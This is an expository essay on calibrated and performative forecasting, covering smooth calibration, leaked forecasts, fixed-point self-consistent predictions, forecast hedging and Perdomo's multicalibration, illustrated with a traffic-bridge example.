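A method that succeeds whatever happens cannot contain much information about the future. Vovk and Shafer suggest that its results are better called descriptions of the past than predictions. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, prefer the word "backcasting", because the forecaster chooses today's number to offset past errors. Calibration is also a limited measure of how useful a forecast is. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 10 per cent before each dry day and 90 per cent before each wet one is not, though most people planning a picnic would find her forecasts more useful.

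The theorem does not require secrecy. Vovk and Shafer also describe a version in which the forecaster announces the number before the weather occurs, and their conclusion still holds as long as the weather does not respond to the draw. A meteorologist could therefore announce a randomly chosen probability on the radio without undermining the result, because the announcement does not affect the weather. But a chance device whose results the audience can calculate in advance, such as a computer program with a known starting value, amounts to a fixed method and offers no protection.

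### Leaked forecasts

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, compare the standard game, in which the forecaster and the other player choose simultaneously, with a "leaky" game, in which the other player sees the realized forecast before choosing. They note that no procedure, random or otherwise, can guarantee calibration in the leaky game. The proof is the rule from Dawid's reply, in which the rainmaker sees the number, then makes it rain if the number is below 50 per cent and keeps it dry otherwise. Every number the forecaster might draw then misses by at least 50 percentage points, so the probabilities he uses to draw it make no difference.

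A weaker standard, smooth calibration, can be met even if the draw leaks before people act. Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 29.99 and 30.01 per cent as unrelated. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent. The rates of rain are 5 and 80 per cent, both far from the forecasts, but the two groups together have 90 rainy days out of 300, which is exactly 30 per cent. Smooth calibration systematically pools neighbouring forecasts like these.

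To define it, write c_t for the forecast on day t and a_t for the weather, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The ordinary calibration error over T days is

K = (1/T) Σ_t |ā_t − c_t|

where ā_t is the average of the weather over all days with exactly the same forecast as day t. The smooth version replaces "exactly the same" with a weight Λ(c′, c) between 0 and 1, which determines how much a day with forecast c′ counts when we judge the forecast c. The smoothed weather and the smoothed forecast for day t are the weighted averages

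- ā_t^Λ = Σ_s Λ(c_s, c_t) a_s / Σ_s Λ(c_s, c_t)
- c_t^Λ = Σ_s Λ(c_s, c_t) c_s / Σ_s Λ(c_s, c_t)

and the smooth calibration error is

K^Λ = (1/T) Σ_t |ā_t^Λ − c_t^Λ|

A forecast has full weight against itself, so Λ(c, c) = 1. The weights must also change gradually, by at most L times the amount that c′ moves. A forecasting procedure is (ε, L)-smoothly calibrated if, after some fixed number of days, K^Λ stays at or below ε, whatever the other player does and whichever weights within the limit L an auditor uses.

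A simple choice of weights is the "tent", Λ(c′, c) = max(0, 1 − |c′ − c|/δ). The weight falls in a straight line from 1 for identical forecasts to 0 for forecasts δ or more apart. The corresponding limit is L = 1/δ.

Foster and Hart show how easily a forecaster can satisfy this standard against the rule that defeats ordinary calibration. He announces 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 per cent on even days. The odd days are then dry and the even days wet. With a tent of one percentage point (δ = 0.01), each forecast counts with a weight of 0.98 when we judge the other, which gives these figures:

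| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50.01% | 49.99% |
| Weather | Dry | Rain |
| Frequency of rain after exactly this forecast | 0% | 100% |
| Smoothed frequency of rain | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Smoothed forecast | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The ordinary error is just over 50 percentage points, and the smooth error is about half a point.

The gradual weights are essential. Vovk and Shafer consider an auditor who instead sorts forecasts into four bins, each 25 points wide. The rule still defeats the forecaster, because the boundary at 50 per cent separates forecasts of 49.99 and 50.01 per cent. The limit on L is also needed, because if the auditor narrowed the tent to 0.02 percentage points, neither forecast would count towards the other, and the error would return to 50 points. So the forecaster has to know beforehand how finely the auditor will distinguish between forecasts.

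Alternating between two numbers succeeds against this one rule. Foster and Hart's main theorem shows that, for any ε and L, some procedure is (ε, L)-smoothly calibrated against every opponent. The procedure can be deterministic, use only a fixed number of recent days, and choose all its forecasts from a finite list. Because a deterministic procedure has no random draw to leak, the guarantee holds even if the other player sees every forecast before acting.

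Opinions differ on what this weaker guarantee is worth. Hart's lecture slides list its implications for forecasting as "nothing good", since it only makes the test easier to pass, and he values it mainly for its uses in game theory. Foster and Hart are more favourable in their later paper, arguing that people who respond gradually to a forecast will do much the same at 49.99 as at 50.01 per cent, and so lose little when an auditor pools the two. That is a fair defence for a traveller deciding whether to pack an umbrella, but not for the rainmaker of the example, whose behaviour flips between those two numbers. Whenever the forecaster says "about 50 per cent", her weather is certain, and anyone who knew her rule could predict it from the second decimal place.

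Smooth calibration achieves more when people's response varies gradually with the forecast. Suppose the forecast is of the share of drivers who will cross the bridge, and this share is a fixed, continuous function of the published figure. Foster and Hart show that a smoothly calibrated forecaster must then, on most days, announce a figure close to the share that results from it.

### A forecast on the radio is a leaked forecast

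The traffic service reads out its report before drivers leave home, so it is playing the leaky game, and Foster and Vohra's theorem does not apply however the service chooses its odds. This is still true if it draws from a list of probabilities instead of from "jam" and "clear", because drivers hear the number drawn and can react to it.

The service could return to the standard game by keeping its envelope sealed until the evening, but that would withhold the forecast from the people who want it. Foster and Hart (2021) illustrate the practical value of calibration with a traveller in an unfamiliar city. If she knows that the local forecasts are calibrated, she can follow a simple rule, such as taking an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70 per cent, without studying the forecaster's habits. She has to hear the forecast before she goes out, which is harmless because her umbrella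 does not affect the rain. Drivers also need the forecast before they go out, but their decisions determine whether there is a jam.

Published draws might still work without a guarantee, because Foster and Hart's negative result concerns the worst possible audience, and real drivers are presumably less determined to prove the forecast wrong. But suppose that drivers react only to the number they hear, and in the same way every evening. The chance of a jam after the service announces a number v is then R(v), whatever the odds of drawing v were. The published draws are calibrated only if R(v) = v for every number the service ever draws, that is, only if each number is self-consistent. If such a number exists, the service can announce it every afternoon without randomizing. If none exists, no choice of odds will make the published draws calibrated in the ordinary sense.

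## Publishing a probability that people react to

At the bridge, a service that can say only "jam" or "clear" makes either forecast false by publishing it. If the service instead announces the chance of a jam, it can choose any number from 0 to 1, and the actual chance changes with the number it announces. If the actual chance changes without jumps, at least one announced number will match the chance it produces.

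### The results of 1954

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a forecaster who can make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one. In their model, as Palacio-Vera describes it, the market price of a commodity depends on the price that suppliers expect, which in turn depends on the published forecast. In the same year, Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which lead some voters to join the side shown ahead (the bandwagon effect) and others to rally to the side shown behind (the underdog effect). Both papers showed that if the outcome lies within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will still be correct after publication. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is getting the private prediction right.

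Suppose a candidate would win 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and she gains a fifth of a point for each point by which a published forecast puts her above 50 per cent. If a forecaster publishes 52 per cent, she gets 52.4 per cent. If he publishes 52.5 per cent, she gets exactly that. If voters favour underdogs, so that she loses a fifth of a point for each point instead, the forecast that comes true is about 51.7 per cent.

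The general proof for a single number starts with the response function R, on its scale from 0 to 1. Let g(r) = R(r) − r be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the published forecast r.

1. At r = 0, g equals R(0), which cannot be negative.
2. At r = 1, g equals R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
3. If R is continuous, so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere in between.

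Where g is zero, R(r) = r, and the forecast is self-consistent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument by pointing out that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without crossing the diagonal or lifting the pencil. If R never rises as r rises, its graph crosses the diagonal only once, so there is only one self-consistent forecast. Otherwise there may be several.

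With three possible outcomes, such as "clear", "slow" and "jam", a forecast is a list of probabilities instead of a single number. The proof then needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, the general result used in the 1954 papers. Foster and Hart similarly divide calibration methods into deterministic ones that use fixed points and random ones that use the minimax theorem.

### From quantities to probabilities

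The forecasts of 1954 were of quantities, namely a price and a share of the vote. Anybody can check a forecast price against the actual price on a single day, but nobody can confirm from a single evening that the chance of a jam was 53 per cent. The proof also works for probabilities because a chance, like a share of the vote, lies between 0 and 1, but R(r) must then be the chance of the event, and a forecast is "correct" if it equals that chance.

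The idea of publishing probabilities seems to have come later. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, borrowed the term "public prediction" from Grunberg and Modigliani and compared firms' subjective probability distributions with the "objective" distributions of outcomes. But he was describing what firms privately expect, and his market example uses only the expected price. He thought a public prediction would have little effect unless it drew on inside information, because firms would already expect roughly what economic theory predicts. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, came closer by asking for a "statistically correct" public prediction in an economy with uncertainty. He found that such a prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

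By 1985, statisticians were considering events whose chances depend on the stated chance, such as the weather in Oakes's paper. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct if it equals the distribution of outcomes that results from making it, and they link this definition to the 1954 papers. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, apply the same condition to an AI system that publishes probabilities.

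The mathematician and cosmologist John Barrow rejected Simon's argument. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, he wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Votes are discrete, so the share of 10,000 voters who choose a candidate can only move in steps of a hundredth of a percentage point. But if different voters switch at different forecasts, the share moves one small step at a time, and some forecast will be within one step of the actual result. The objection matters when thousands of voters switch at the same forecast. It doesn't matter for a published probability that the event is discrete, because a jam either happens or doesn't, but it can have any chance of happening.

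### The two remedies at the bridge

Suppose, as before, that the chance of a jam is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.7p when the service publishes the probability p. The self-consistent probability is then 9/17, or about 0.53, the same number as the odds that gave the random report its overall match. The results for drivers are quite different:

| | Random report, "jam" with odds 9/17 | Published probability of 9/17 |
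|---|---|---|
| Chance of a jam on a given evening | 0.2 after "jam", 0.9 after "clear" | 0.53 |
| Expected jams in 1,700 evenings | 900 | 900 |
| Overall match | Yes | Yes |
| Report-by-report match | No | Yes |
| Mean squared error | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The mean squared error is the average of (y − p)², where y is 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear bridge. A flat statement has a squared error of 1 when it is false and 0 when it is true, so the random report's mean squared error is the share of its announcements that are false, about 0.85. The published probability misses by 8/17 on evenings with a jam and by 9/17 on the others, so its mean squared error is 72/289, or about 0.25.

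However, a service that knew nothing about the bridge could also score 0.25 by always announcing 50 per cent, since it would miss by one half every evening. The published 53 per cent matches how often the bridge jams, but it does not help anyone predict which evenings it will jam. In statistical terms, it explains none of the variance in the outcomes, a weakness of calibrated forecasts that Perdomo emphasizes.

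The service can do a little better if it distinguishes wet evenings from dry ones. Suppose the response is 0.95 − 0.5p on wet evenings, when fewer drivers want to wait for a train, and 0.8 − 0.8p on dry ones. The self-consistent figures are then 63 per cent for wet evenings and 44 per cent for dry ones. Perdomo uses the term "multicalibration" for a match that holds within groups like these as well as for each report. If half of the evenings are wet, the error falls only from 0.25 to 0.24, but a driver who hears 63 per cent learns something about that particular evening.

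### What makes the response continuous

Drivers differ in how much risk of a jam they will accept. A driver with a flight to catch may take the train when the service announces 20 per cent, while another crosses the bridge unless a jam is nearly certain. If the probabilities at which drivers decide not to cross are widely spread, raising the published figure by one point deters only a few of them. In the earlier example, 8,500 of the 10,000 drivers crossed after "clear" and 6,000 after "jam". Suppose the same numbers cross after announcements of 0 and 100 per cent, and the other 2,500 drivers' cutoffs are spread evenly in between. Each additional point then deters 25 drivers, so the number of cars is 8,500 − 2,500p, where p is the published probability expressed as a fraction.

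Voters can be spread out in the same way. Cukierman (1986), in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls*, modelled voters who care about a candidate's position and ability, some of whom have no direct knowledge of ability. Those without it treat a good poll as a sign that the candidate is able. A slightly better poll therefore wins over only those whose political views left them almost undecided, so the candidate's share rises gradually.

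The chance of a jam can change abruptly even when the number of cars changes gradually. Suppose the bridge jams whenever more than 7,500 cars arrive and never otherwise. Announcing any probability below 40 per cent then brings too many cars and causes a jam, while announcing 40 per cent or more prevents one. The chance of a jam drops from 100 per cent to zero when the announcement reaches 40 per cent, so no announced probability is self-consistent, even though the drivers' cutoffs are spread out.

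Whether a jam occurs has to depend partly on chance, and at a real bridge the chance could come from breakdowns and weather, which change how many cars the bridge can carry. If its capacity is equally likely to be anywhere between about 5,290 and 8,860 cars, the chance of a jam after an announced probability of p is exactly 0.9 − 0.7p. After an announcement of 53 per cent, about 7,175 cars set out, and on 53 per cent of evenings the bridge cannot carry that many.

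Chance in the drivers' own decisions also makes the response continuous, but smooths it less. Suppose the capacity is always 7,500 and each driver decides partly at random, independently of the others, with the same average number of cars as before. The number who cross has a standard deviation of about 43. The chance of a jam falls from 98 to 2 per cent as the announcement rises from 36.5 to 43.5 per cent. There is a self-consistent figure, about 40.4 per cent, but the response is very steep around it.

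The 1954 results assume that societies respond continuously to a published probability. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that this assumption conflicts with what we know of social life, so the results rarely apply. This doubt is reasonable where many people watch the same threshold, or where they hear every figure above one half as "likely". It is weaker where people face different costs and decide for themselves. Continuity therefore has to be checked case by case.

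### One person who reacts to the number

The economist Bryan Caplan says that anyone who thinks physics determines what he does should be able to tell him whether he will raise his arm in five seconds, taking into account his reaction to being told, and he promises to do the opposite. The blog post *Fixed points and free will* points out that a trivial computer program could also defy predictions, by reading one binary digit and printing the other, so the failure of definite predictions proves nothing about free will. The post suggests telling the person a probability instead. If the chance that he acts varies continuously with the probability he hears, at least one probability will still be correct after he hears it.

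But if his reaction to each number is fixed, he is certain either to act or not to act, so R(p) is always 0 or 1. A self-consistent p must equal R(p), so the forecaster is back to two definite statements, 0 and 1. R is continuous only if he does the same thing whatever the number is.

Suppose someone acts exactly when the published chance that he will act is below one half. Each forecast makes his action either certain or impossible, so only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be correct. But he acts if he hears 0 and doesn't act if he hears 1, so no probability is self-consistent. The rainmaker followed this rule. The same problem can arise with a cutoff other than one half. In the discussion of *Fixed points and free will*, the post's author describes someone who picks the second of two options if the forecast gives the first at least a 75 per cent chance, and otherwise picks the first. Any forecast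 for the first option then misses by more than 25 percentage points.

A government can behave like this too. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if and only if the forecast chance of widespread Covid-19 infections exceeds one half, and infections are widespread if and only if policymakers do not impose it. No single probability can then be correct. Boeken and colleagues propose publishing two forecasts, one of infections with distancing and one without. Both can be correct because the announcement affects infections only through the policy, which each forecast takes as given. At the bridge, a conditional forecast might give the chance of a jam for each number of cars. But drivers would still not know how many cars to expect, because that depends on how they react to the forecast.

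A person can make a self-consistent forecast possible again by leaving some of the decision to chance. If he acts with probability 1 − p after hearing a forecast of p, then a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. One commenter on the post suspected that Caplan would be unimpressed by this, since it replaces his thought experiment with a different one. The objection is fair, and it applies to published probabilities in general. A driver who asks whether the bridge will jam and hears "53 per cent" has been correctly told how likely a jam is, but not whether there will be one.

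Another commenter combined the two remedies. He imagined a predictor who finds that 70 per cent is self-consistent, then rolls a ten-sided die and predicts the act on seven rolls out of ten. If the person does not see the roll, the prediction is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. If the self-consistent figure is 50 per cent, the prediction is right only half the time, and the commenter concluded that such a predictor has no predictive power. The post's author disagreed, because somebody who hears "50 per cent" could choose "left" every time, and a long record would then show that the figure was wrong. The commenter was judging the die's definite predictions, which at 50 per cent are no better than guesses, while the author was judging the stated probability, which is a claim about frequencies that can be true or false.

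### When the right number is fragile

A continuous response guarantees that a self-consistent number exists, but the number may be of little practical use if the response is steep. Suppose the chance of a jam is 1 for any announcement up to 49 per cent, falls in a straight line to 0 at 51 per cent, and stays there. An announcement of 50 per cent is then right, but if the service announces 50.5 per cent, the chance of a jam is 25 per cent, an error of 25.5 points.

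The size of such errors depends on the slope. If the response falls by s points for each point that the forecast rises, a forecast that is e points away from the self-consistent number misses the true chance by (1 + s)e points. At the bridge s is 0.7, so a mistake of half a point produces an error of 0.85 points. In the steep example s is 50, and the same mistake produces an error of 25.5 points. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent is harmless at the bridge, where a forecast of 53 per cent gives a chance of 52.9. It could ruin the forecast in the steep case if the self-consistent number lay between two whole percentages.

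If people's response changes steeply with the published probability, a forecaster who cannot choose that probability precisely enough has much the same problem as if the response jumped. She may do better to switch between two nearby numbers than to keep searching for the exact one.

### Finding the number by repeated correction

A service that does not know the response function could look for the self-consistent number by trial and error. It announces a figure for some time, observes how often the bridge jams, and announces that frequency next. If it starts with the engineer's private estimate of 60 per cent, the next four figures are 48, 56.4, 50.5 and 54.6 per cent. Each correction overshoots 53 per cent, but the distance to it shrinks by 30 per cent each time.

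The outcome again depends on the slope. Each correction multiplies the remaining distance by s and reverses its direction, so the figures settle down if s is less than 1. If s is exactly 1, as with the response 1 − p, the service that starts at 60 per cent alternates between 60 and 40 forever. If s is greater than 1, the swings grow. In the steep example above, a service that starts at 50.5 per cent goes to 25, then 100, then 0, and then alternates between 100 and 0, even though it started only half a point from an exactly correct figure.

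Smaller corrections can stop the oscillation. Suppose the service moves only a fraction α of the way from the figure it announced to the frequency it observed:

new p = p + α(R(p) − p)

Each correction now multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − α(1 + s), so the figures settle if α is less than 2/(1 + s). In the steep example, the service must move less than 4 per cent of the way each time. With α = 0.02, a service that starts at 60 per cent comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the right figure after nine corrections.

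So far we have assumed that the service knows the exact chance of a jam after each announcement, but in practice it sees only whether each evening had a jam. When the true chance is near one half, a frequency measured over 100 evenings is typically off by about five points. Reducing this error to one point takes 2,500 evenings, or almost seven years. The service can save time by updating its forecast every day, announcing the share of all evenings so far that ended in a jam. Each new evening changes this share less as the record grows. If the response is continuous, never rises with the forecast and does not change over time, the announced share settles at the self-consistent number.

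Perdomo observes that the 1954 proofs established that correct forecasts exist but did not show how to find them efficiently. He gives a general method that requires no prior knowledge of how people respond to the forecast. The method converts existing algorithms for day-by-day calibration into a single predictor. After n observations, the predictor's average error on a chosen list of tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The response need not be continuous, but the predictor may have to draw its published probability at random.

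### How much the forecaster must know

Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast, so a correct figure may exist that nobody can find. The correct figure also depends on the degree of belief. Suppose that only half of the bridge's drivers believe the service, and that the response is halfway between 0.9 − 0.7p and the 60 per cent chance of a jam without an announcement. The self-consistent figure then rises from 53 to about 56 per cent. A service that overestimated its credibility and announced 53 per cent would see jams on 56.5 per cent of evenings. The error is small only because the chance of a jam at the bridge changes gradually with the announced figure.

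Palacio-Vera's alternative lets people learn from experience. Besides the hermits mentioned earlier, who avoid the crowd, his model has "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Each person chooses between two actions and has a critical value, the share of others taking the first action at which he or she would be indifferent. The forecaster knows how these critical values are distributed, but not what people expect or whether they will believe her. After each period, people compare the share they expected, Z, with the actual share, Y, and revise their expectation to

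new Z = Z + α(Y − Z)

This is the same rule as for the service's partial corrections, but here the audience makes them.

If everyone is a hermit and α is 1, people expect whatever happened last time and the system oscillates forever. Suppose half of them would take route A in equilibrium, but they expect 70 per cent to do so. Only 30 per cent take it, so next time they expect 30 per cent, but 70 per cent take it. If α is 0.8 instead, the expected share goes from 70 per cent to 38, then 57, then 46, approaching 50. A mixture of hermits and trackers also settles down, and it does so after a single round of revision if there are equal numbers of each.

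When hermits are a significant part of the group and people correct only part of their error, a forecaster who announces the equilibrium share will eventually be right even if many people ignore her, so she no longer needs to know how credible she is. But this result is weaker than the 1954 one, which concerned a forecast that is correct as soon as people have reacted to it. A driver wants to know about tonight's traffic, and the equilibrium may have shifted before traffic reaches it. Palacio-Vera also acknowledges that the model excludes threshold effects, which include traffic jams.

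If everyone is a tracker, there is no single equilibrium to predict. Palacio-Vera's example is a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to. If they fully believe a forecast of the share who will keep their deposits, whatever share is forecast comes true. If they only partly believe it, the public forecast fails, but a forecaster who knows how much they believe it can still privately predict the correct share. In one of his examples, the forecaster announces a share of 7/8, knows that the actual share will be half of what she announces, and privately predicts 7/16.

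When people react to a published probability, self-consistency is too easy to achieve. Suppose a regulator announces the chance that a bank will fail, and depositors' reactions make the true chance equal to the announced one. Announcements of 0, 50 and 100 per cent are all perfectly calibrated, but their mean squared errors are 0, 0.25 and 0, and 0.25 is the largest error that any announcement could produce. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every test of calibration and still have the largest possible squared error among the available predictors. The regulator's choice of figure also sets the bank's chance of failure, so the regulator is making policy as well as forecasting.

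*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes to take this choice away from the forecaster, here an "oracle" that reports how likely events are. The oracle would answer with a range of probabilities set by a rule fixed in advance. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how answers affect events, the range runs from the probability without any announcement to the self-consistent probability that one would reach by asking repeatedly. If a bank had a 20 per cent chance of failing without an announcement and repeated questioning led to 70 per cent, the oracle would answer "20 to 70 per cent". Depositors would learn how much their own reactions matter, but would still have to decide how to act on such a wide range.

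## Choosing at random between nearby probabilities

No single published probability is self-consistent for the bridge that jams whenever more than 7,500 cars arrive, because the chance of a jam drops from 100 per cent to zero when the announced probability reaches 40 per cent. In such a case the service can combine the two remedies by publishing one of two probabilities at random, one on each side of the drop.

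The arithmetic is simplest when the jump is at one half. Suppose that drivers follow the rainmaker's rule, so that the bridge jams exactly when the announced chance is below 50 per cent. Each afternoon the service tosses a coin between 49 and 51 per cent, the same draw that protected the forecaster from the sceptic. Over 1,000 evenings it can expect these results:

| Announcement | Evenings | Jams if the figure were right | Jams that occur |
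|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 500 | 245 | 500 |
| 51% | 500 | 255 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The average announcement is 50 per cent and the bridge jams on half of the evenings, so the announcements are exactly right on average. Yet each one misses the true chance of a jam by 51 percentage points.

A coin toss between "jam" and "clear" would also give these drivers an overall match, but 49 and 51 per cent have the advantage of being close together. Someone who remembers only that the service said "about 50 per cent" will find that the bridge jams about half the time.

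If the jump is elsewhere, the odds have to change. At the 7,500-car bridge, the service could announce 39 per cent with probability w and 41 per cent otherwise. The bridge jams only after the lower figure is announced, so the frequency of jams equals the average announced probability when w = 0.39w + 0.41(1 − w), which makes w about 0.40. The bridge then jams on about 40 per cent of evenings, close to both published figures.

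### Gradual and sharp tests

Whether an auditor would object to the 49-or-51 scheme depends on how she groups the evenings. In the general formula that Perdomo uses, she gives each evening a weight c(p) that depends on the published figure p, and then calculates the average of c(p)(y − p). Under the coin toss this average is

½ · c(0.49) · 0.51 − ½ · c(0.51) · 0.51 = 0.255 · [c(0.49) − c(0.51)]

The result depends only on how differently she weights the two figures.

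| Weight given to an evening with figure p | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 for every evening | 0 |
| p itself | 0.005 |
| Falls in a straight line from 1 at 40% to 0 at 60% | 0.026 |
| 1 below 50%, 0 otherwise | 0.255 |

If the weight changes by at most L times the change in p, the error is at most 0.0051L. The service can make this limit about ten times smaller by announcing 49.9 or 50.1 per cent instead. But however close the two numbers are, an auditor who counts only the evenings with a figure below 50 per cent will find an error of more than a quarter.

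Many people use forecasts in this second way. Suppose a driver takes the train whenever the announced chance of a jam is at least 50 per cent. When the service announces 49 per cent, she drives and gets stuck. On the other evenings she takes the train, and the bridge is empty. Her decision is wrong every evening, whereas a driver who ignored the service and always drove would be right half the time.

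*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, 2025) points out that measures that change gradually with the forecast suit machine-learning predictors, which do not distinguish between tiny differences, but decision-makers switch abruptly from one action to another. A predictor can therefore do well on a gradual measure and still mislead people who act on its forecasts. The measure in *U-Calibration* (2023) is meant to protect any decision-maker who trusts the forecasts, whatever her costs and benefits. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) gives an example in which arbitrarily small changes to forecasts of one half must raise the total error on such a measure from zero to an amount proportional to the number of days. The paper's proof also shows that no measure can change gradually, protect every decision-maker, and give a good score to a forecaster who knows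 the true chances.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a compromise called "cutoff calibration error", which is the largest error over all ranges of published figures. The error for a range I is the absolute value of E[(y − p) · 1{p in I}]. This measure covers people who act whenever a forecast passes some threshold. For the draws of 49 and 51 per cent, it is 0.255.

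By contrast, the "distance to calibration", the smallest average change that would make the forecasts calibrated, is at most 0.01. Replacing every 49 and 51 in the records with 50 would produce a perfectly calibrated series, since the bridge jammed on half of those evenings. This correction works only in retrospect, because the bridge would never have jammed if the service had announced 50 per cent each afternoon.

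### Why no choice of odds passes both one-sided tests

The service might hope to do better with other odds, or by drawing from a longer list of numbers. Under the rainmaker's rule it cannot do much better. Let w be the probability that the published figure is below one half, and consider one test for each side of the jump:

- A = E[(y − p) · 1{p < ½}]
- B = E[(p − y) · 1{p ≥ ½}]

A measures how far jams exceed the low figures, and B how far they fall short of the high ones. Then:

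1. After a figure below one half, a jam is certain, so y − p = 1 − p, which is more than ½. Hence A is at least w/2.
2. After any other figure, there is no jam, so p − y = p, which is at least ½. Hence B is at least (1 − w)/2.
3. Together, A and B are at least ½, so at least one of them is ¼ or more.

The draws of 49 and 51 per cent give 0.255 for both, close to the best possible result. The proof holds however the service draws its figure, provided that drivers react to the figure they hear. Hartline considers adding random noise to forecasts to make them safer for decision-makers. That would not help here, because drivers would react to the noisy figure and the bound would still apply.

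A smaller jump does less damage. Suppose that the chance of a jam is at least a after every figure below some cutoff k, and at most b after every other figure, with b < k < a. The same argument shows that one of the two tests must miss by at least

(a − k)(k − b)/(a − b)

The bound is 0.25 for the rainmaker and 0.24 for the 7,500-car bridge. If the chance drops only from 55 to 45 per cent when the announced probability reaches one half, the bound is 0.025, which most drivers could tolerate.

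### Forecast hedging

So far the service has known where the jump is. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart give a rule for choosing between neighbouring numbers that needs only the past record. The forecaster announces whole percentages, or more generally multiples of 1/N. For each number x, he keeps track of the gap

G(x) = (rainy days after forecast x) − x · (all days with forecast x)

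and tries to stop the sum of the squared gaps from growing quickly. If he announces c and the weather is a (1 for rain, 0 for dry), then G(c) changes by a − c, and its square changes by

2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)²

The last term is at most 1, so the forecaster concentrates on the product G(c)(a − c). If some number has a gap of zero, he announces it and the product is zero whatever the weather. Otherwise the gap at 0 per cent must be positive, because the share of rainy days cannot be below 0 per cent, and the gap at 100 per cent must be negative. The gap therefore changes from positive to negative between two neighbouring numbers. He picks one of the two at random, with odds that make the average gap zero.

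Suppose that it has rained on 55 of the 100 days with a forecast of 49 per cent, a gap of +6, and on 37 of the 80 days with a forecast of 50 per cent, a gap of −3. The forecaster announces 49 per cent with probability 1/3 and 50 per cent with probability 2/3. The average product is then

- if it rains: ⅓ · 6 · 0.51 + ⅔ · (−3) · 0.50 = 0.02
- if it stays dry: ⅓ · 6 · (−0.49) + ⅔ · (−3) · (−0.50) = 0.02

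Rain would make the record for 49 per cent worse and the record for 50 per cent better, and dry weather would do the opposite. The two effects cancel except for a small remainder, which arises because the numbers are one point apart. Foster and Hart call this hedging, as when an investor holds assets that offset each other's losses.

They prove that a variant of the rule, which uses average errors instead of gaps, reduces the expected calibration error to at most 1/(2N) in the long run, or half a percentage point for whole percentages. No method restricted to the same forecasts can guarantee a smaller error. For example, if the chance of rain is half a per cent every day, the nearest available forecasts are 0 and 1 per cent, and both are off by half a point.

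As with the sceptic's bets, the cancellation fails if the rainmaker hears the draw before she acts. If she makes it rain only when the draw is 49 per cent, the average product rises to ⅓ · 6 · 0.51 + ⅔ · (−3) · (−0.50) = 2.02. This version therefore doesn't protect a traffic service whose drivers hear the draw.

Foster and Hart's other version uses no random draw that could leak. For every possible forecast p, the forecaster calculates a weighted sum of his past errors, giving more weight to errors made at forecasts near p, instead of keeping a separate gap for each number. The weights change gradually with p, so the sum does too. He can therefore announce a number at which the sum is zero, or one of the endpoints if the sum never changes sign. His forecasts then stay calibrated even if people hear the number before they act, but only by a gradual standard of the same kind as smooth calibration.

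### Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo turns such algorithms into a predictor that works for any audience whose reactions stay the same over time. Write x for what the forecaster knows about a case, such as the weather on that evening, and p for the published probability, which the predictor may draw at random. As before, the outcome y may depend on x and the realized p in any way, even with jumps. Given a list C of tests, he calls the predictor ε-performatively multicalibrated if

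|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C

In each round of training, an online algorithm, one that learns as the data arrive, chooses a rule for turning x into a probability. The service publishes that probability, people react, and the algorithm uses the outcome to choose its next rule. After n rounds, the service stops training and keeps all n rules. For each new case, it picks one of them at random, with equal odds, and publishes that rule's probability for the case.

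The old rules remain useful because people react to the number they hear. If the service draws the rule from round 40, people respond just as they did in round 40. The expected error of the random predictor is therefore the average of the expected errors of the n rules. The algorithm has kept the total of the actual errors small during training, and the differences between actual and expected errors are a matter of luck, which mostly evens out. Perdomo shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

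Regret(n)/n + 4 · √[(log|C| + log(1/δ))/n]

Here Regret(n) is a guaranteed limit on the algorithm's total error on any test over n rounds, |C| is the number of tests, and each test takes values between −1 and 1. The first term accounts for the algorithm's own errors and the second for chance.

For a list of tests that are continuous in p, Perdomo uses the K29 algorithm, for which Regret(n) is at most √(n|C|). With ten tests and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the error is about 12 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 1.2 points after a million. A service that makes one announcement a day would need more than 27 years to complete 10,000 rounds. The bound covers the worst possible audience, so the actual errors may be much smaller. Still, the method looks better suited to schools or hospitals, which make predictions about many people at once.

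K29 works like Foster and Hart's version without a draw. Leaving out x, it calculates for every possible forecast p the sum

S(p) = Σᵢ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)

over all past rounds, where k(p, pᵢ) is the sum of c(p) · c(pᵢ) over the tests in the list. If S(1) is zero or more, it announces 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, it announces 0. If neither holds, it searches for a number where S is zero.

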